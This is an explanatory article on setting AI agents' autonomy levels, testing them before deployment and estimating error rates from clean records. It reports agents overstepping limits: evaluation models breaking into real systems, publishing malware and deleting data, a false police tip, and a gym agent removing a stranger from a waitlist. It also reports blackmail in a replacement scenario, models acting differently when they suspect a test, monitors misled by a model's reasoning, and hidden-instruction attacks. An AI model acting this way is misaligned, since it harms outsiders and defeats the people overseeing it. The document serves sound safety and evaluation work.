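The scale helps developers design how a user and an agent work together, but it doesn't specify which role suits which action. Users can say in advance which actions need their approval. Otherwise the approver role depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem. A company that has sorted the actions beforehand can rely less on the agent's judgement.

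*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the oil company ExxonMobil. It uses one five-level scale for what a system can do and another for what the company permits it to do. The permission level can't exceed the capability level, so a system at capability level 3 can have permission level 3 at most. Reviewers then decide whether the risk is acceptable and choose a lower permission level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at level 1, the system needs a redesign.

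One of the company's systems helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. The system is at capability level 3, which would allow it to carry out tasks under supervision, but the company holds it to level 2, where it only makes recommendations. Zheng and colleagues explain that nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and that interpreting the reports often takes an engineer's experience. A wrong choice of equipment also can't be undone once the equipment is down the well.

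A second ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is more capable, at level 4, and has permission level 3. A bad repair could corrupt other data, but staff can check the results against reliable records and undo the repairs. The company therefore gave more autonomy to the system whose mistakes are easier to find and fix.

This method makes it harder to argue that an agent should act simply because it can. However, it assigns one level to a whole system, and permission level 3 covers both agents that need approval for each action and agents that can act without approval if their actions are reversible. The decision about acceptable risk comes from a separate questionnaire that the company already used. Zheng and colleagues have yet to study how consistently different teams assign the levels.

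Zeltser's matrix is the most useful of these schemes for sorting because it sets a level of autonomy for each type of action within a workflow: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The five levels run from fully manual to independent with later audits. In one of Zeltser's examples, an agent that cleans up firewall rules may disable an unused rule on its own, but an engineer must approve deleting it permanently. Each row of the matrix also lists who is responsible for the agent's actions and what could still go wrong.

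Zeltser classes a change as writing if the agent can fully undo it in the same system, with its existing permissions and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it counts as deleting. Disconnecting a laptop from the network is writing because the agent can reconnect it, but stopping a running program is deleting because the program's memory is lost.

The team still has to choose the level in the matrix by judging an action's possible damage and reversibility. The matrix's types are also broad. Refunds of $20 and $5,000 both count as spending, so the team has to add its own limits.

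### Sorting a customer-service agent's actions

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle complaints. The table gives a starting level for each action in live work, assuming the agent has already done well in tests on past cases.

| Action | Starting level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an account | The agent acts alone | A wrong read changes nothing. The agent can open only the account of the customer it is helping, because the data is private. |
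| Draft a reply | The agent drafts alone and a person sends | Staff can correct a bad draft, but nobody can recall a message the customer has read. |
| Propose a refund | The agent proposes and a person decides and pays | Staff can check the proposal against the order before any money moves. |
| Pay a refund under $50 | The agent pays after a person approves | Money is hard to get back, but each loss is small and the order record provides a check. |
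| Pay a refund of $5,000 | The agent only recommends and a person pays | One mistake costs more than 100 small ones. Such refunds are also rare, so evidence about them builds up slowly. |
| Close an account | The agent only recommends and a person closes | The customer may lose store credit and order history, and reopening the account may not bring them back. |

The two refunds show why reversibility alone can't determine the level of autonomy. Hsu and colleagues class all movement of funds as irreversible, whatever the amount. The shop can still consider letting the agent pay small refunds alone one day, because it can afford some mistakes of that size. How many correct payments the shop should see before then is a statistical question. The shop also needs a rule for amounts between $50 and $5,000, and the cautious choice is to treat them like the larger refund.

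*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) reaches a similar arrangement for a fictional bank's assistant. The assistant may read account data and prepare payments without asking, but the client must approve each payment. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions in real organisations.

The starting levels depend on details of the business. If the shop's software keeps a closed account intact for a month and lets staff reopen it with one click, closing an account is much less serious. If customers can spend store credit from a refund within seconds, paying refunds as credit protects the shop less than it seems to.

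### Small actions that add up

Small refunds can add up to a large loss. Suppose the shop later lets the agent pay small refunds without approval, and customers discover a complaint that always gets a $45 refund. If 300 of them use it over a weekend, the shop loses $13,500, even though the agent never exceeds its limit. Requiring approval may not prevent this, because a reviewer who sees one reasonable request at a time can miss the pattern.

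Cuneo and colleagues say a decision about an agent's autonomy should cover the total exposure and the order of its actions, as well as each action separately. The shop would therefore rate "all small refunds in a day" as its own action. Hsu and colleagues include limits on the size and rate of transactions among their controls. If the shop's payment software stopped the agent at $1,000 a day, the shop would lose at most $2,000 over the weekend.

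### Actions that combine into something nobody rated

Reading an account and sending a reply may each seem safe, but an agent that can do both can send one customer's address to another. The same problem arises when several agents share a job. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. Together the agents can make a payment that none of them could make alone, so Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole.

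Software can also take account of what an agent has already done. Waghmare and Sufi built a check that, once an agent has read data, applies the strictest class to any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tried it on recordings of attacks in which hidden instructions had taken control of an agent. They could identify the action involved in 29 successful attacks. The check would have paused the agent before all 29 actions, while a rule that paused the agent only before changes would have caught 18. The check added nine pauses across the 1,209 ordinary runs.

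All 11 additional catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. An agent can pass data to a website in the address it requests, even though most people would class the visit as reading. When the researchers counted these visits as ordinary reads, the check caught only 18 attacks.

### Actions wrongly thought reversible

An undo command can restore the earlier state and still cause damage. In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a further edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the saved original. This removed the agent's mistake but erased the colleague's edit every time. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's edit when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's. When both edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

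The same problem occurred in a database. Removing a table that the agent had created also destroyed a row that someone had since added to it. Afterwards the database looked as it had before the agent acted, so the recovery would have passed a simple comparison of the two states. A useful test of an undo command therefore includes changes made after the agent's action.

*POLAR* (2026) describes software that looks for a sequence of steps to reverse a proposed action before allowing it. People write the rules about which steps reverse which actions, and the paper acknowledges that those rules may be wrong, so the software could still misjudge whether an action can be undone.

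An action that seems simple can turn out to be irreversible. In Australia, a man asked his AI assistant to book gym classes, and it made bookings further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. ABC News reported the case on 10 August 2026, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described it in a notice the next day.

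According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the user had asked to move up the list. The agent found that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the user then asked the agent to put the other person back. The agent replied that it couldn't, citing the system's authorisation checks.

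The agent could take a name off the list but could not add it again, so the action failed the condition that the agent can restore the earlier state without help. Even if gym staff had stepped in, someone else might already have taken the place. The harm also fell on a stranger who had never agreed to let an agent act.

Better ratings alone might not have prevented this, because the user probably wouldn't have thought to list "remove another customer" as an action. ASD describes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to avoid giving them broad access. It also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may involve other users or outside services. For a company, the list offers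 real protection only if software blocks every action that isn't on it.

Sometimes the best response to a bad rating is to change the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or prompt can't make an action easier to undo, but better tools can. The online shop could replace "close account" with "suspend account for 30 days" and leave the final closure to staff. A wrong suspension would still annoy the customer, but staff could lift it and nothing would be lost. The shop could then reasonably let the agent suspend accounts with a person's approval, but still only recommend closures.

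## Testing an agent before it is allowed to act

The starting levels for the online shop's agent were based on the assumption that it had already done well in tests. Teams usually begin with tests in which a mistake does no harm and move towards ones that resemble real work. They replay past cases, try the agent in a simulated environment, have testers attack it, run it in shadow mode and finally let it take a few reversible actions on live cases. A good result in any one of these tests leaves important questions unanswered. Tests can also cause damage, as several did in 2026.

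The team should test the agent with the tools, permissions and instructions it will have in live work. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that a test result applies to a whole system: the AI model, the software that gives it tools and memory, the environment it works in and whoever delegates authority to it. They cite research on a coding agent whose performance depended substantially on the commands and feedback its software provided. A high score for the same model in another company's software is therefore weak evidence of how the shop's agent will perform.

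### Replaying past cases

In a replay, the agent works through cases that people have already handled, using only the information those people had at the time. The shop might give it 2,000 old complaints and compare its refund decisions with those of the staff. A replay takes few resources, so the team can repeat it whenever it changes the agent. The team can also include every known fraud attempt from the past three years, whereas live work might take months to produce a handful.

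In a replay, the agent can't ask a customer a question that nobody asked at the time, so replays test single decisions better than whole conversations. The team also has to remove anything staff added to a file after the decision, such as a note that the bank reversed the payment.

Old records and even carefully designed tests contain mistakes. In τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, the agent talks to simulated customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left those tasks out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and accuracy rose significantly for the agents they tested. The agents also looked less overconfident, because the faulty key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. A shop's archive of complaints probably has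 errors too, so someone should check a sample before using the archive to grade an agent.

### Trials in a simulated environment

A simulation lets the agent act and see what happens next. The shop could build a copy of its order system with invented customers and a fake payment service. If a payment times out, the agent might try again and pay twice, which a replay would not reveal.

The team can also cause problems deliberately. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded requests without changing their meaning. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording. A shop should therefore test its agent with both "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

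An agent can do well in a simulation for the wrong reasons. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites earlier work showing that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores and that evaluations seldom detect this. The team should check the simulated database to see whether the right customer got the right refund, rather than rely on the agent's report. Even then, a simulation that resets after every run can't show whether staff could repair the damage if the agent made the same mistake in the live system.

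### Attacks by testers

Replays and simulations mostly reveal mistakes the agent makes when nobody is trying to trick it. Testers should also try to make the agent misbehave, particularly by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, a tester might submit a complaint whose attachment tells the agent to send the refund to a different account. The agent should treat that text as part of the complaint, not as an order. If it obeys, the team should check whether the agent's permissions would have stopped the payment.

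A failed attack doesn't prove that an agent has no weaknesses. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude chat assistant could open, to stop hidden instructions from making it send a user's private data to an attacker. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, the restriction reliably blocked the obvious version of the attack, but an outside tester found a gap in it.

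Attackers can also keep trying. If a hidden instruction works only 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 300 complaints has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should therefore repeat each attack many times and report how often it worked.

### Scoring shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent handles the same complaints as the staff on the same day, so the test covers current products, policies and frauds that an archive or a simulation may lack. The shop should not give the agent working payment credentials during this stage, since telling it not to pay is much weaker protection.

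The simplest score is agreement, the share of cases in which the agent and the staff made the same decision. Suppose that out of 1,000 refund requests, the staff and the agent each approve 900, and that they agree in 920 cases. Agreement of 92% sounds high, but an agent that approved everything would reach 90% without reading a single complaint. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

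kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each approved 90% of requests at random would agree 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and an agent that approves everything scores 0.

Kappa still doesn't show who was right in the 80 disagreements. To find out, the shop needs blind adjudication, in which an experienced employee who handled none of the cases judges both decisions without knowing which is the agent's. The team has to shuffle the order and remove clues such as writing style, or the reviewer may side with colleagues. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the 920 agreed cases, because the agent and the staff can make the same mistake. Three wrong decisions in a sample of 100 would suggest about 28 among all 920.

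| Result of the blind review | Agent's errors | Staff's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements where only one side was wrong | 40 | 25 |
| Disagreements where both were wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Agreed decisions that were wrong (estimate) | 28 | 28 |
| Total | 73 | 58 |

(In the other 10 disagreements, either decision was acceptable. Both sides can be wrong if the request should have gone to a specialist.)

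By this count the agent is only slightly worse than the staff. But suppose three of its errors would have paid refunds to people who had broken into someone else's account, and the staff made no such mistake. In the total, each of those three counts the same as a mistaken refund for a scratched mug. The shop should count serious errors separately and define them before it sees the results. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare but catastrophic failures.

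### What shadow mode can't show

The human decisions used as a benchmark may be wrong in ways that blind review doesn't fix. If the shop has always refused valid claims about one courier, the staff and the reviewer may both think refusal is correct, and an agent that pays them will look unreliable. Later facts, such as whether a bank reversed a payment or a customer produced proof, are a better standard where they exist.

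However, the shop only gets such facts about decisions it carried out. If the staff refuse a refund that the agent would have paid, nobody learns what the customer would have done with the money. The shop therefore has no evidence about the consequences of the agent's decisions in the cases where the agent and the staff disagree.

### A small live trial

Only real actions can fill that gap, so the last test lets the agent take a few that staff can undo. The shop could let the agent pay refunds under $50 as store credit that customers can't spend until the next day. Staff would check every payment and cancel the wrong ones before customers can spend them. The shop may also keep human approval at this stage. If the shop assigns requests to the agent or to staff at random, it can compare how many customers in each group complain again or claim twice. Without random assignment, the agent might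 get the easier cases.

Zhu and Cai argue that an agent's powers should grow only where, among other conditions, there is evidence that people can detect its failures and recover safely. The shop can test this by planting some wrong payments in the trial and timing how long staff take to find and cancel them.

A short trial provides little evidence about rare errors and none about actions it leaves out. If an agent issues store credits correctly for a month, that isn't evidence that it can close accounts correctly. Staff will probably watch the trial more closely than they watch routine work a year later, and by then customers may have learned which complaints the agent always refunds.

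### Why average success misleads

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of its test cases. If its failures are random and independent, its chance of handling the same request correctly eight times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or only 43%. This measure, the chance of succeeding on all of k attempts, is written pass^k. For an agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt:

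pass^k = p^k

Many tests report pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. For the same agent, pass@8 is above 99.99%. This is useful to a programmer who can run the agent eight times and keep the version that works. But if eight customers have the same complaint, the agent gets one attempt with each, and there is a 57% chance that at least one customer gets the wrong result.

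The 43% depends on failures being random. Another agent might handle nine kinds of complaint perfectly and always fail on the tenth. If all ten kinds are equally common, it also averages 90%, but it would succeed eight times out of eight on each of the nine. The shop could let it handle those nine and give the tenth to staff. The team can't distinguish the two agents by running each test case once, so it has to run each case several times.

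Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing, files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers scored the consistency of its results on each task as:

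consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A true success rate of 90% corresponds to a score of 0.64. The researchers then averaged the scores across tasks.

They found that consistency was low across all the models, including recent ones, and that models often failed on tasks they had shown they could solve. Overall reliability, which also covered how well models handled rewording and technical faults and how well they predicted their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

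Recent models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Their stated confidence also matched their average success more closely, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A shop that sends refund cases to staff only when the agent reports doubt could therefore miss many errors.

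Rabanser and colleagues used only two tests, which can't represent everything agents do. They ran each test with one software set-up and had an AI model judge the rule violations. Newer models may also do better. The study is still good evidence that a team can't infer reliability from a model's accuracy. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

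### Tests that harmed outsiders

Testing an agent safely depends on keeping its actions inside the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent's actions were not contained. The company published it on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much fuller investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

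All four cases began as exercises in which a Claude model had to find a secret piece of data on a fictional target's computers. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. The consequences differed:

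- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository used by programmers. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised the mistake.
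- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It tried to abandon the task, but according to SecurityWeek a flaw in the set-up prevented this. It then broke into outside systems.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had first scanned about 141,000 test records, but the search it used to select them had missed some. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

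In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

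Models also took unintended actions during ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic judged these cases, some of which involved US government websites, much less severe than the earlier ones and their real-world impact minimal.

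In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used its form to submit a false tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it should stop.

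### When an agent takes a situation for a test

In July, Anthropic thought the cybersecurity incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had changed its view and regretted using what the models wrote to make strong claims about what they believed.

The change followed experiments with the recorded incidents. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single results from the run to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that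 the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had been reckless. The company also suggested that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when unsure, because many of their training tasks are simulations.

The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first looked, because when the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

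Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercises. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every run with such an action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Sometimes Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were right that they were in a simulation, so some of these actions may be less worrying than they look.

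An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models control of a fictional company's email and let them discover that they were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

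Both studies sorted runs by what the model wrote, so neither proves that the model's view of the situation caused its behaviour. But together they make a good test record harder to interpret. An agent that behaves better when it suspects a test looks safer in testing than it is. If an agent takes more risks because nothing seems real, it may look less safe than it is, but it may also take those risks in live work that it mistakes for a test. A team that knows only that its agent can recognise tests can't tell which way to correct the results.

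Comparing results from different tests can help show whether an agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test. If the shop's agent refuses 99% of suspicious claims from invented customers but only 90% of similar claims in shadow mode, the team should not rely on the simulation. The team can also run the same case with more and less realistic details and see whether the decision changes. It is also worth searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests, although that reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced the decision.

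Tests can also miss a problem because nobody thought to create the conditions that would reveal it. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised accepting failure when a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

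### What a test environment must guarantee

These incidents suggest several requirements for any organisation that tests an agent's actions:

- The network has to isolate the agent, whatever its instructions claim. An automatic check can try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if it succeeds. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cybersecurity incidents.
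- The environment should contain no working passwords, payment details or contact details of real people. If the agent gets out anyway, it then has less to misuse.
- The instructions should state which systems and actions the test covers. None of the four exercises stated which systems were in scope. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had forbidden logins, purchases and other actions but, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, had not ruled out submitting forms. Software that blocks everything except a list of permitted actions would have closed that gap.
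- The agent must be able to stop, and the scoring should count stopping as correct when a task has no permitted solution. Otherwise the test rewards exactly the persistence that caused these incidents.
- A monitor outside the agent's control should be able to end the run at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitors that halt a run if the model probes the boundaries of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.
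- Someone should review the records promptly and be responsible for telling anyone affected. The Philadelphia police learned of the July tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Monitors need testing as well. One monitor that Anthropic used to review records afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. A team should therefore have one monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and another that doesn't.

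Isolation makes tests less realistic, and an agent may more easily recognise a sealed environment as a test. Saved copies of web pages and old customer records with personal details removed can restore some realism without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic has accepted this loss of realism for now. By the time it published the October report, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

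## How much evidence is enough

Suppose the online shop's agent has done well in its tests, and staff have since checked 300 of its small refunds without finding a serious error, such as paying a thief who has broken into a customer's account. The shop is deciding whether to let the agent pay these refunds without approval. That record is still consistent with a serious error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 serious errors in the next 10,000 refunds. Whether the shop can accept that depends on how much an error costs and how many errors human review would catch. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and often they don't.

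### What a clean record rules out

If an agent makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* cases without one is (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 5% error rate has a 60% chance of getting through ten cases cleanly, so ten clean cases are weak evidence against that rate. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

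(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* once *n* is above 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Serious errors in 10,000 refunds at that rate |
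|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Many teams rely on small samples. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), common advice for testing AI systems is to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases. A set that size is good for finding faults, but it can't show that an error rate is low. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that controls what agents may do, criticise the rule that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals. They calculate that an organisation needs 59 clean cases if it can tolerate a 5% error rate, and 598 if it can tolerate 0.5%.

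The upper limit describes how high the agent's error rate could plausibly be. After ten clean cases it is 25.9%, but the best guess for the chance that the next case goes wrong is lower. For someone who began by thinking every error rate equally likely, that chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%. After 300 clean cases, it is 1 in 302, or about 0.3%.

If staff find one serious error among the 300 refunds, the formula has to include the chance of exactly one error:

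(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05

If the shop finds one serious error in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.6%. To show a rate of 1% or less while allowing for one error, the shop would have had to plan on 473 cases from the start. The limit also rises if the people checking the refunds miss errors. If they catch only four in five serious errors, the limit is 1.2% even when they find none in 300 cases.

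Even at a low error rate, errors add up when an agent works all day. Taneja and Weber point out that at a rate of 0.5%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of at least one failure. The shop should therefore first decide how many serious errors it can accept. If that is ten in 10,000 refunds, it needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

### Why testing can't rule out rare disasters

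For very rare disasters, the same formula requires an impractical amount of testing. Kalra and Paddock applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

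That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. If the cars do kill people, but 20% less often than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would need to drive just as many miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries, and the fleet could drive that far in two months. A company can therefore have strong evidence about frequent, moderate harms and almost none about the worst ones. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

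Aviation engineers already knew the problem. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, complained that the article on self-driving cars mentioned neither of its two aerospace predecessors. One of these was by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, who examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. Suppose someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t* hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini showed that the chance of it running for another *s* hours without one is then:

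t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without one. For the same chance of a billion hours without a failure, someone would first have to watch it run without one for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. Each fix may also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini found that a developer's good record on earlier products helps only a little, because few developers have made enough similar products.

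One of their responses, useful for AI agents, is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs the software to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needs more safety than that must get it from separate protective systems. The shop's equivalent is the daily limit in its payment software. No realistic number of clean refunds could show that the agent will never empty the company's bank account, but a working limit of $1,000 a day prevents the agent from doing so.

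### Counting evidence from before the trial

The shop already has some evidence when the trial starts, because it has replayed old cases and run simulations. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence as a prior, a statement of how likely each error rate seemed before the trial. But a full prior covers every possible rate, and people usually have to invent most of it. When the data contain no failures, those invented details can determine the result.

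Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied to self-driving cars, the assessor states how confident they are that the system meets a target. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. When there have been no failures, the worst prior puts all the assessor's confidence exactly at the target and all their doubt just above the limit they want to rule out. The resulting confidence that the error rate is within the limit is:

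θ(1 − t)^n ÷ [θ(1 − t)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n]

Here θ is the prior confidence, *t* is the target, *L* is the limit and *n* is the number of clean cases. Suppose the refund agent's target is an error rate of 0.1%, and the shop wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 1%.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the 0.1% target | Clean refunds needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
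| 10% | 569 |

The simple formula gives 299. For cars, Zhao and colleagues replaced the 275 million miles with a figure that depends on how confident the assessor is that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The figure is 69 million miles at 90% confidence and 476 million at 10%.

The prior justifies checking fewer cases only to the extent that there are good reasons for it. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to meet their targets. Few organisations can answer that about AI agents yet, so a prior of 90% would be hard to defend. The shop also mustn't use the same 300 refunds both to form its prior and to update it. Even with a justified prior, no number of clean cases can support a claim stricter than the target.

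Another way to handle limited evidence is to let the agent's workload grow with its record. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes this approach for aircraft. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, but the fleet may eventually make 100 million. The test flights can't justify confidence in all 100 million, but together with other assurance they may justify flying a few aircraft for six months. If those months go well, they help justify a larger fleet for the next six.

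The shop could likewise let the agent pay 30 refunds alone, check all of them afterwards and then allow a larger batch. If the shop started with no opinion about the agent's error rate, 300 refunds without a serious error imply a 91% chance that the next 30 will also have none, but only a 50% chance for the next 300.

### When review is worth its cost

The shop can use the error rate to decide whether review is worth having. Under the earlier rule, if delay costs almost nothing, review is worth having when the share of errors caught, multiplied by the error rate and the loss per error, exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a serious error costs $500 on average, including compensation and investigation, and a review takes $2 of staff time. The table uses the 1% upper limit as the error rate. The 13.6% catch rate comes from research on human approval, discussed in the next section.

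| Share of errors caught | Loss per error | Value of each review | Worth $2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $500 | $4.50 | Yes |
| 13.6% | $500 | $0.68 | No |
| 13.6% | $50,000 | $68.00 | Yes |

In the case shown in the middle row, letting the agent act alone would lose the shop an average of $5 per refund, which is a lot when the refunds are all under $50. The shop would do better to improve the review or keep the payments with staff.

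The rule can also show how long a record has to be before the shop can drop review. Replacing the error rate with 3/n and rearranging gives:

clean cases needed ≈ 3 × share of errors caught × loss per error ÷ cost of a review

If reviewers catch 90% of errors, 675 clean cases are enough when an error costs $500, but 67,500 are needed when it costs $50,000. A shop that pays a few dozen large refunds a year will never collect that many cases, so a person should keep deciding those refunds.

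This calculation is deliberately cautious, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits to be conservative may backfire when they feed into later decisions. If the shop had too few reviewers and assigned them to the actions with the highest upper limits, they would check the actions with the fewest past cases, which may not be the ones with the most errors.

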